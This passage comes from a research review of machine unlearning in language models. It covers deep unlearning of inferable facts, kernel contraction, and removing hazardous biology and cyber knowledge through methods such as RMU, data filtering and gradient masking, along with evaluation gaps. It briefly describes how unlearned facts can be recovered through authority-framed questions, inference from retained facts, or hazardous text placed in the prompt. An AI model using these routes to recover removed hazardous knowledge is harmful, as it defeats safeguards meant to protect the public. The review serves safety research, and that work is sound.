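|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, tested on pet breeds | 31.5% | 74.9% | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| Dog, tested on general images | 83.1% | 88.1% | 38.0% | 84.3% |
| Dog and cat, general images | 71.4% | 90.3% | 2.1% | 83.5% |
| Dog, cat, food and plants, general images | 77.0% | 90.0% | 22.1% | 82.7% |

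The hyperbolic model forgot more of the target concepts but also retained less of its other knowledge. The first row is the closest to a test of whether erasing a concept also erases its subconcepts. The two models recognized 73% and 71% of the dog breeds before unlearning, so the drop shows that removing "dog" also affected the breeds. But the data used for unlearning consisted of pictures and captions related to dogs, and many of these probably showed or named particular breeds, so the models may have unlearned those breeds directly.

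After unlearning, the hyperbolic model's representations of texts about dogs had moved toward those of texts about cats. Pujol Vidal and colleagues interpret this as a reorganization of the hierarchy, which may also explain the extra damage to kept concepts. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot that distorts distances, and they ran each experiment only once. Their published scores on a third image set, CIFAR-10, are identical to those in the last two rows, which looks like a copying error.

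### What carries over to language models

The damage to similar concepts is probably the result that carries over best to language models, because RippleBench found the same pattern there with different methods and a different target. The survival of bicycles is harder to generalize, because a model can draw a bicycle without inferring anything from a general concept of vehicles. In a language model, erasing "vehicle" could remove the answers about bicycles that the model derives from the general concept while leaving those it has stored directly, and an image test cannot distinguish between the two.

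Another difference is that the image experiments often begin with a single word, while unlearning in language models usually begins with a collection of texts. A forget set about vehicles would mention bicycles and trucks by name, so unlearning it should affect them more than erasing the word "vehicle" does. Erasing a word is more like making a ROME edit to "bird", which may fail to change an answer about sparrows for much the same reason that erasing "vehicle" fails to block a prompt for a bicycle.

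None of the image experiments tests exceptions to default rules. A penguin is as much a bird as a sparrow is, so a method that erases every bird correctly erases both. Testing whether an exception survives requires asking about properties, such as whether a penguin can fly, as well as category membership.

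## Can an unlearned fact be inferred from what remains?

Erasing a general concept can leave its subconcepts in place, as the image experiments showed. Deleting a single fact can also fail because the facts that imply it survive. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. After unlearning, a model may stop stating this but still name Xavier Ross as both Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who asks for both facts can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child. (Wyatt could be a stepson, but Wu and colleagues treat their family rules as having no exceptions.) The user can make this inference even if the model can't, so the poor results of edited models on chains of facts offer little protection.

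### Deep unlearning and minimal sets

Let $K$ be the facts a model knows and $R$ a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and everything the rules derive from the set's own members. Unlearning that removes the facts $U$ deeply unlearns a target $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R),$$

so that the rules can no longer derive $k$ from the remaining facts. Deleting everything would achieve this too, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. This is a set of deletions that blocks the target, while no smaller part of it does.

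Suppose the model knows only four facts about the family: the target, Wyatt's father, Camila's husband, and Xavier's wife. The last two imply each other because marriage is symmetric. One minimal set of facts to delete contains the target and Wyatt's father. The other contains the target and both marriage facts, because if only one marriage fact were deleted, it could be inferred from the other.

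Recall is the share of a minimal set $U^*$ that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the method kept:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}.$$

| Facts deleted | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
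| Target only | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| Target, Camila's husband | Yes | 67% | 100% |
| Target, Wyatt's father | No | 100% | 100% |
| Target, Camila's husband, Xavier's wife | No | 100% | 100% |
| All four | No | 100% | 0% |

If recall is below 100%, the target can still be inferred from the remaining facts, because any deletions that block the inference must include a complete minimal set, which would make recall 100%. So although a method with 67% recall deletes a larger share of a minimal set than one with 50%, the target can still be inferred in both cases.

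Logicians had studied the same problem thirty years earlier. In *Kernel contraction* (1994), Sven Ove Hansson developed a way to give up a belief by breaking every minimal proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a $p$-kernel as a set of beliefs that implies $p$ and has no smaller part that does. An incision function chooses at least one belief to remove from each kernel. With the family rules fixed, the target has three kernels: the target itself, Wyatt's father with Camila's husband, and Wyatt's father with Xavier's wife. The only ways to break all three without an unnecessary deletion are the two minimal sets above. Kernel contraction includes AGM's standard method for belief bases as a special case.

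### The first measurement

To test deep unlearning, Wu and colleagues created EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules for deriving family relationships. They invented the data because the test required them to know every fact and rule, and real databases were too incomplete, sometimes listing one country as another's neighbour but not the reverse.

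They trained four models on the facts and then made each model unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vector and Who's Harry Potter. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter trains a similar copy, then lowers the original model's probability of producing the words the copy favours. The table shows average accuracy once recall reached at least 80%.

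| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, removing one fact made the model lose 23% of the facts it should have kept. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning can require deleting more than ten facts. The damage was greater close to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

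The 80% threshold is lenient, since the target fact can still be inferred whenever true recall is below 100%. However, the measured recall may be too low, because finding the best-matching minimal set can be NP-hard and Wu and colleagues searched a random sample. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, and an unlearning method might have removed a set that they missed.

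Larger models generally did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that these models better capture how facts are related, so unlearning one fact affects the right related facts. They didn't test this explanation.

### Facts from ordinary training

A real fact often supports another without strictly implying it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that unlearning might remove from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leave the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They tested Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B) on 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database built partly from Wikipedia.

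For each target, the researchers looked for chains of up to three facts leading from its subject to its object. They took candidate facts from the database and kept those that the model confirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from these facts alone. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating, so 100% would mean that the target had become impossible to infer. The direct score, used for comparison, measures only the model's confidence in the target.

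| Model and method | Direct score | Score with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO | 69.0% | 58.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 79.6% | 62.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5, gradient ascent plus training on other facts | 70.2% | 53.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5, SCRUB (learns from the original model's predictions) | 96.3% | 94.1% | 60.7% |

These are four of 40 runs. The first and third have the highest scores with supporting facts among the runs that kept at least 80% of nearby answers. Unlearning that looked nearly complete had usually also damaged the surrounding knowledge, including the supporting facts.

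Wei and colleagues emphasize that accounting for supporting facts lowered the score by more than 30% in over half of the runs. These drops are relative to the direct score, and many of the largest came from runs in which unlearning had barely worked. In one run, the direct score was only 3.7%, so a fall to −0.3% counts as a drop of 108%.

The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets, but some of its inferences are uncertain. In one example, the model forgot that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto but knew that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owned the building. These facts make the forgotten fact a good guess but don't prove it. The researchers also found that facts the model held with low confidence could help the judge, so ignoring them makes unlearning look more successful than it is.

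*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) used facts from Wikidata to test whether an unlearned model could itself infer the target fact. In Llama 3, NPO scored 63.5% for forgetting on direct questions but 40.6% on questions that reached the target through a chain of facts. The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 100% on both. It suppresses the target while training the model to keep closely related facts. That may be enough if the model has to do the reasoning, but the facts it keeps could include the ones from which someone else can infer the target.

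### Finding the supporting facts and cutting them

Unlearning the supporting facts first requires finding them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), which works with existing unlearning methods. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, DUMIC proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the model for facts about Ron and collect the people and things it mentions. A tool called the Jacobian lens adds others that are present in the model's internal states but missing from its answer.
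2. Ask whether and how each of these is related to Ron, then continue outward from them until a path reaches Ginny or becomes too long. One path leads through Arthur Weasley, the father of both.
3. Have a language model judge whether the facts on each path together support the target, and discard paths that don't. Also discard facts that the original model doesn't hold confidently.
4. Choose the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, and unlearn it together with the target.

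The last step is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, DUMIC chooses the cut $C$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{t \in C} u(t).$$

It therefore prefers to remove facts that the model holds less confidently, much as AGM gives up the least entrenched beliefs first.

The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to build a reference graph of 4,122 facts from the seven *Harry Potter* novels. For each model (Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base), they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as unlearning targets. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus DUMIC's cut. For Qwen, these sets contained 100, 616 and 236 facts.

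The path score is 1 if the model loses any fact on the path. Otherwise, it is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The table gives average path scores as percentages, followed by the share of nearby answers that stayed the same.

| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | DUMIC's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 80% / 89% | 96% / 71% | 93% / 75% |
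| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 56% / 95% | 95% / 61% | 88% / 89% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 55% / 89% | 100% / 0% | 69% / 91% |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 39% / 93% | 100% / 20% | 58% / 84% |

With all five methods on both models, DUMIC's cut had a higher path score than unlearning the targets alone. On Gemma, unlearning every supporting fact with gradient ascent broke all the paths but also left the model unable to pass a test of general reasoning. DUMIC avoided this, but on Qwen it always changed more nearby answers than unlearning the targets alone.

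Part of the improvement comes from the larger forget set. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's target-only set to 236 examples, DUMIC's advantage with gradient ascent shrank from 12.7 to 5.5 points. Across the five methods, the advantage ranged from 3.3 to 16.7 points. Choosing the supporting facts evidently helped, but less than the main comparison suggests.

The results also depended on whether unlearning changed all the model's weights. When the researchers trained Qwen with LoRA instead, unlearning only the targets gave negative path scores with three of the five methods, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting facts overall. With NPO, DUMIC raised the score from −17% to 34%, far below the 93% it reached with full training.

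#### Paths that remain open

A target can still be easy to recover when the average path score is high, because one intact path is enough. The search found at least one path for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but not necessarily every path. On Gemma it kept 1,376 paths, while a search of the reference graph kept 2,794. DUMIC can't deliberately cut a path it hasn't found, which may be one reason for its lower scores on Gemma. On Qwen, the average score fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200, and the researchers suggest that poorer coverage of the additional targets may partly explain the drop.

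Even a complete search for paths would only approximate kernel contraction, because some proofs are not paths. Suppose a school has four houses and a model has unlearned which one a pupil belongs to. If the model retains the facts that the pupil is not in the other three, the answer can be inferred by elimination, although no chain of facts leads from the pupil to the right house. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks with multi-hop questions also focus mainly on chains.

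A deleted fact might also be recoverable from other facts. DUMIC could delete the fact that Arthur is Ron's father while the model retains the fact that Arthur's wife is Ron's mother. DUMIC may find and cut this detour as another path to Ginny, but longer detours can exceed its length limit. Wu and colleagues' procedure for finding minimal sets addresses this by also looking for proofs of every fact it deletes. DUMIC can also delete more than necessary. Once it combines the verified paths into one graph, facts from different paths may form a new path that supports no inference, and the cut has to break that path too.

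A similar difficulty arises when training examples are removed instead of facts. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) defines a support closure, which adds to the forget set every training example whose removal would make the target noticeably harder to recover. But if two examples independently support the target, removing either one alone may not make it any harder to recover, and the definition would then include neither. Kernel contraction would remove both, because it breaks every proof of the target. The paper's method only approximates the definition, so it may not share this weakness.

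### Are well-connected facts harder to remove?

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether a fact with many connections is more likely to survive unlearning depends on the method. Extra connections might help a fact survive because unlearning may have more proofs to break. They built one graph of *Harry Potter* characters, places and events and another of US senators from 2000 to 2010, linking names that appeared together in the source texts. They then asked four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, 1,200 questions about each subject, made up of 300 basic questions in one plain and three persuasive versions.

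They call a question more entangled if it mentions more names that are close to the central figures in the graph. If $f(n)$ is how often the question mentions name $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central figure, the score is

$$\sum_n f(n) \times 0.85^{h(n)}.$$

Before unlearning, the more entangled a question was, the more likely the models were to answer it correctly (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). Unlearning with a version of Who's Harry Potter that trains the model toward generic answers lowered the correlations to 0.16–0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on other material made them negative for every model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

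To test whether entanglement causes the difference, they reworded questions to raise or lower their entanglement scores. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it appears, because rewording replaced phrases such as "the legislation" with the name of a bill, which may simply have made a question easier. It is also puzzling that, before any rewording, models unlearned with gradient ascent answered 37% of the highly entangled questions correctly and 13% of the least entangled, since a negative correlation implies the opposite.

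The score describes how a question is worded, not how many ways there are to prove its answer, so it can't show whether a fact with more kernels is harder to unlearn deeply. After gradient ascent, wording questions as if on behalf of an authority raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 17 percentage points for every model and subject, so a test that uses only plain questions may miss facts that remain.

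### Unlearning an inherited property

If a model unlearns "sparrows fly" but keeps "sparrows are birds" and "birds fly", it can still infer that sparrows fly. Those two statements form a kernel, a minimal set that implies the unlearned fact, so kernel contraction has to remove one of them as well.

| Further change | Cost to sparrows | Cost to other birds | How the property could return |
|---|---|---|---|
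| Remove "sparrows are birds" | Lose wings and every other property inherited through birds | None | Feathers and beaks suggest that sparrows are birds |
| Remove "birds fly" | None | Robins and eagles no longer inherit flying | A narrower rule, such as "songbirds fly" |
| Keep both, but exempt sparrows from the rule without saying that they can't fly | None | None | Someone ignores or removes the exemption |

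These losses depend on the model deriving the properties. If it also stores facts such as "robins fly" separately, removing the general rule does less harm, but unlearning "sparrows fly" then also requires deleting any stored copies of it.

Blocking the inference that sparrows fly may require more deletions if the rule "birds fly" is removed than if the link "sparrows are birds" is removed. Booth, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*, work through a case of the same form, in which $p \to q$ (sparrows are birds) and $q \to r$ (birds fly) imply $p \to r$ (sparrows fly). If the set of beliefs is logically closed, it also contains the weaker rule that anything that is both a sparrow and a bird flies. This rule and the link give a second proof that sparrows fly. Removing the link breaks both proofs, while removing "birds fly" leaves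 the second one intact, so another deletion is needed.

DUMIC's costs don't suit the choice between cutting the link (sparrows are birds) and cutting the rule (birds fly). A model is probably about equally confident in both statements, so they would have about the same cost, but far more knowledge depends on the rule. A better cost for a hierarchy would count the other conclusions lost with each statement. For a single subconcept, this would usually favour cutting the link. If the developer wanted to remove flight from most kinds of bird, cutting the rule could do less damage.

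However, the link is hard to cut completely. A model that has lost "sparrows are birds" may still know that sparrows have feathers, lay eggs and build nests. As with Mount Fuji's crater, such facts can make the conclusion a safe guess without proving it. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models extend properties partly by resemblance, so a model might still treat sparrows as birds without the link.

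The exemption in the last row is possible only because "birds fly" is a default rule. It does the least damage, but both statements remain in the model, and a person could infer the answer from them. It also makes later deletions risky, because deleting the exemption would let the default apply to sparrows again. This can't happen with the strict rules that Wu and colleagues use, where deleting more facts never makes a target easier to derive.

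None of these experiments tests the choice between a link and a rule. Dahal and colleagues include category links from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, but they report their main results for chains of facts only on Wikidata, because questions about everyday knowledge often have several valid answers. EDU-RELAT could be adapted to test this by replacing its families with invented categories and giving some of them exceptions. The model would also have to be able to forget the rules, which Wu and colleagues kept outside the model when they deleted facts.

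## What does this mean for removing hazardous knowledge?

A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology from a model could state the task as a default rule with exceptions, where the model should know biology except for what enables weapons. That exception has its own exceptions, such as what doctors and vaccine researchers need to know about diseases that could be used as weapons. As long as each exception falls inside the one before, the narrowest rule applies, as it does for baby bats.

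The hard topics belong to two categories. Viral vectors, for example, are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them, but Li and colleagues also include them among the risky topics in WMDP. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. The topic inherits "keep" from medicine and "remove" from weapons-related research. Neither category lies inside the other, so preferring the more specific category doesn't resolve the conflict, just as it doesn't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist.

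This is only an analogy, because "keep" and "remove" are decisions rather than facts. A skeptical reasoner can reserve judgement about Nixon, but a developer who reserves judgement about knowledge of viral vectors has in effect kept that knowledge. The developer can't make the choice by logic alone, because the network doesn't include how much the knowledge would help an attacker, how much its loss would harm everyone else, or how easily either could find it elsewhere. A developer can, however, approximate credulous reasoning, which keeps both answers in separate extensions, by offering two versions of a model to different users.

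Li and colleagues made these judgements field by field. In biology, they thought some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, could be removed with little harm to defence. In cybersecurity, most knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers, so they suggested giving approved professionals the unrestricted model. In chemistry, they measured hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

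### What WMDP measures and what RMU removed

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, as Li and colleagues describe it, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers still use the benchmark, though in a smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

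Publishing the most dangerous questions would itself be hazardous, so WMDP tests closely related knowledge instead. Li and colleagues distinguish general knowledge to preserve, expert knowledge that WMDP tests, and sensitive knowledge that they left out. They expect removing expert knowledge to weaken sensitive knowledge too, because expert knowledge includes precursors, neighbours and components of sensitive knowledge. WMDP therefore relies on a ripple effect, which Li and colleagues tested with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but both sets of questions came from the same writing process, so they probably cover closely related knowledge.

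The results below are for CUT, a version of RMU that pushes a model's internal states from those of an expert toward those of a novice instead of in a random direction. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B: before | Zephyr-7B: after | Yi-34B: before | Yi-34B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
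| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

In 2024 this was a large improvement over earlier methods, which either left most of the target knowledge in place or badly damaged the model. But both models lost their virology knowledge as thoroughly as the target knowledge, even though Li and colleagues describe the virology questions as introductory. Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, so anyone who checked only the average would have missed the virology loss. Yi lost 38 points in computer security, compared with 17 on the cybersecurity target, partly because it started with a higher score in computer security.

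The choice of retain set probably contributed to the damage. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers for this purpose but used general Wikipedia text instead. They found that the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. This is a serious problem for a rule with exceptions, since the texts that would best protect vaccine research are also among the most likely to undo the removal.

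Damage to neighbouring subjects also varied when Li and colleagues removed ordinary school subjects from Zephyr. Removing physics lowered its physics score from 38.8% to 22.2% and barely affected mathematics (34.6% to 33.5%). Removing law lowered the law score from 56.7% to 22.9% and the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%. They count the drop in jurisprudence as damage, but jurisprudence is arguably part of law, in which case it should have been removed too. Even with a harmless subject, the measured damage depends on where the tester draws the subject's boundary.

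### Choosing the forget set

Before unlearning can start, someone has to turn a request such as "forget how to make weapons" into a collection of texts. Most benchmarks supply these texts. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this step separately, using songs and books instead of hazardous knowledge. Each request was to stop a model from reciting 50 works while preserving its ability to recite others and to answer factual questions about all the works.

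Finding the relevant texts is difficult even for a song, whose words are known exactly. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a Python file, a news report and a restaurant review. A recent song by The Weeknd also matched documents from before its release, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

To measure recitation, they gave a model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 100. A passage counted as recitable if this probability was at least 0.001. They built some forget sets by searching training data for text that overlapped with the works, and another directly from the test passages. The table shows average results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

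| Forget set | Unlearning method | Fall in recitable passages from the 50 works | Fall in recitable passages from other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| The test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| The test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |

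No combination was selective. Across the six models tested with SimNPO, using the test passages removed 99.4% of the requested passages and 86.3% of those the model should have kept. Wider damage depended on the method. With the same forget set, SimNPO lowered Llama 3.1's score on a reasoning test by 37.6 points, while UNDIAL lowered it by 0.4 points.

Jha and colleagues suggest that forgetting one work affects others because works share phrases. Another possibility is that the models learned to stop reciting memorized text in general, since every example in the forget set was a recitation. If so, a model trained to forget expert texts on dangerous viruses might learn to do badly on anything that reads like expert virology.

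Hazardous knowledge is probably harder to collect than lyrics, because people can express the same fact in many ways. Li and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by using the papers behind the WMDP questions as their biology forget set. This is a milder version of building a forget set from the test itself, and it may have made forgetting look more complete than it was. It could also help explain the gap that *RippleBench* found between WMDP questions and closely related topics.

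### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

Even with a perfect forget set, unlearning would not remove what a model can work out for itself. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A model that has forgotten how a certain software attack works might reconstruct it from harmless basic programming concepts that nobody would want to remove. They conclude that unlearning can't control dangerous capabilities by itself, and consider it most promising for privacy, where the target is an identifiable piece of data.

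This is the problem of deep unlearning on a larger scale. In programming or chemistry, the supporting facts have many legitimate uses, so deleting any of them would reduce the model's usefulness much more than deleting facts about an invented family.

Barez and colleagues add that removing hazardous knowledge can make a model less safe. Such knowledge can also protect people. For example, a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect one in code it writes.

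One reply is that unlearning can be worthwhile without making misuse impossible, because fewer people will manage to rebuild the knowledge if doing so takes expertise and time. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about teaching a model what it lacks. They suggest that the main obstacle may be getting good material to teach it with, since even the fairly harmless WMDP was expensive to produce. They also point out that if a search tool can give a model the missing information, it can give a person the same information directly, so the model adds little. But they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling teaching material relates to its effect.

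The reply is weaker when the model rebuilds the removed knowledge itself, because the user then doesn't need the expertise. Most unlearning experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which often fail to combine two facts. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Tests on small models are therefore weak evidence of what models this capable could infer from the knowledge they retain.

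### Leaving the knowledge out of training

People can often restore knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed, which is a reason to consider never teaching it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using filtered and unfiltered data. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set.
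2. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms.
3. The strong version removed all the others. This was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialized text.
4. A weaker version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which approved those it judged harmless. This reduced removals in that stage to 4.96%.

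Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used in training. The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each possible answer separately, but not when they could compare the answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as existing unlearning methods had withstood.

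It is less clear how much filtering harms neighbouring knowledge. A word list may flag a harmless article about vaccines because it mentions pathogens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions but left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering spares virology, the subject that RMU damaged most.

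Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. They evidently retained enough general biology to understand it. A developer would want to keep that knowledge for medicine, but it also makes the hazardous information usable. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful text, made the information harder to use, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

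O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. By the same reasoning, it should work less well for general concepts, which appear throughout the training data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a filtered model could infer the missing facts from these concepts.

### Keeping the knowledge in one place

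Filtering depends on finding the hazardous documents before training. Shilov and colleagues tested a method that tolerates more mistakes. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, for the unwanted subject and leaves the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, for everything else. Training treats three groups of text differently:

- Text labeled as the unwanted subject changes only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
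- Text labeled as safe trains the model with $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ switched off, so that the rest learns to work alone.
- Unlabeled text can change both parts.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero ($\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$). The method can tolerate missing labels because unlabeled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changes those parameters. In a test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. The model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.5% to 2% of that text.

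The main experiment removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the training text, from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured each model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicted articles on that subject.

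| Result | SGTM | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology removed | Most | Least | In between |
| Neighbouring subjects preserved | In between | Most | Least |
| Biology text needed to relearn the subject | 92 million tokens | 85 million | 92 million |

After RMU, relearning took only 13 million tokens. SGTM's main drawback was that it needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Even the narrow filter made the model worse at neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything, probably because knowing biology helps with medicine. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the target is all of biology.

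These models are far too small for a meaningful WMDP score, and removing a whole subject doesn't test whether exceptions inside it survive. *Gradient Routing* (2024), an earlier version of the approach, came closer to the real task by localizing 20 virology-related tokens in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Even after retraining on virology, the model's prediction loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology texts and only 0.032 higher on general educational text. But the 20 tokens included "vaccine", "antibodies" and "tumor", so the method targeted some of the medical knowledge that a rule with exceptions should protect. A test on general educational text would hardly show the damage to that knowledge.

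With SGTM, a developer can also get two models from one training run by keeping a copy from before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving that copy to trusted users, such as medical researchers.

### What developers rely on in late 2026

Anthropic already offers two versions of one model with the same learned knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release also describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model.

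The safeguards described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) act on requests, sending queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A later update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. It let through far more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

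This arrangement is also a default rule with exceptions, but the exceptions can depend on who is asking. Dual-use biology is restricted by default, and approved organizations are exempt. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar division, with an unlearned model for ordinary users and the original for approved ones. With safeguards outside the model, a developer can add an exception without retraining the model or risking damage to neighbouring knowledge. However, the 85% figure counts only how many diversions stopped and doesn't show whether hazardous requests got through more often.

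Access controls protect only models that the developer hosts. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't control which safeguards other people use, so changes to the model itself matter more. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data by 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. So it is unclear how much today's leading models also rely on filtering.

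### What an evaluation should report

Barez and colleagues list five things to assess: whether unlearning extends to other wordings, spares harmless abilities, runs efficiently, withstands attacks and resists relearning. The virology results show that "harmless abilities" is too broad a category when a rule has exceptions. An evaluation should also report separate scores for the following groups.

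| Group | What it contains | Correct result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Knowledge that enables weapons, tested in new wording | Lost | WMDP, though its questions and forget set share sources |
| Subconcepts | Narrower topics under the target, including some absent from the forget set | Lost | The 122 withheld questions come closest |
| Siblings | Neighbouring topics outside the target, such as ordinary virology | Kept | RMU failed; the filtering study left out virology |
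| Protected exceptions | Vaccines, treatment, biosafety and the ability to recognize danger | Kept | None of these studies tests them separately |
| Inferable facts | Conclusions about the target that follow from what remains | No longer inferable | Tests on families, general facts and fiction |

Security and medical experts should agree on the protected exceptions before unlearning starts. Otherwise, a developer could describe any loss as intended. For topics that belong to two categories, such as viral vectors, the report should state what the developer decided and why.

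The questions also need checking for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above chance without any of the knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The tests for siblings and exceptions need the same check.

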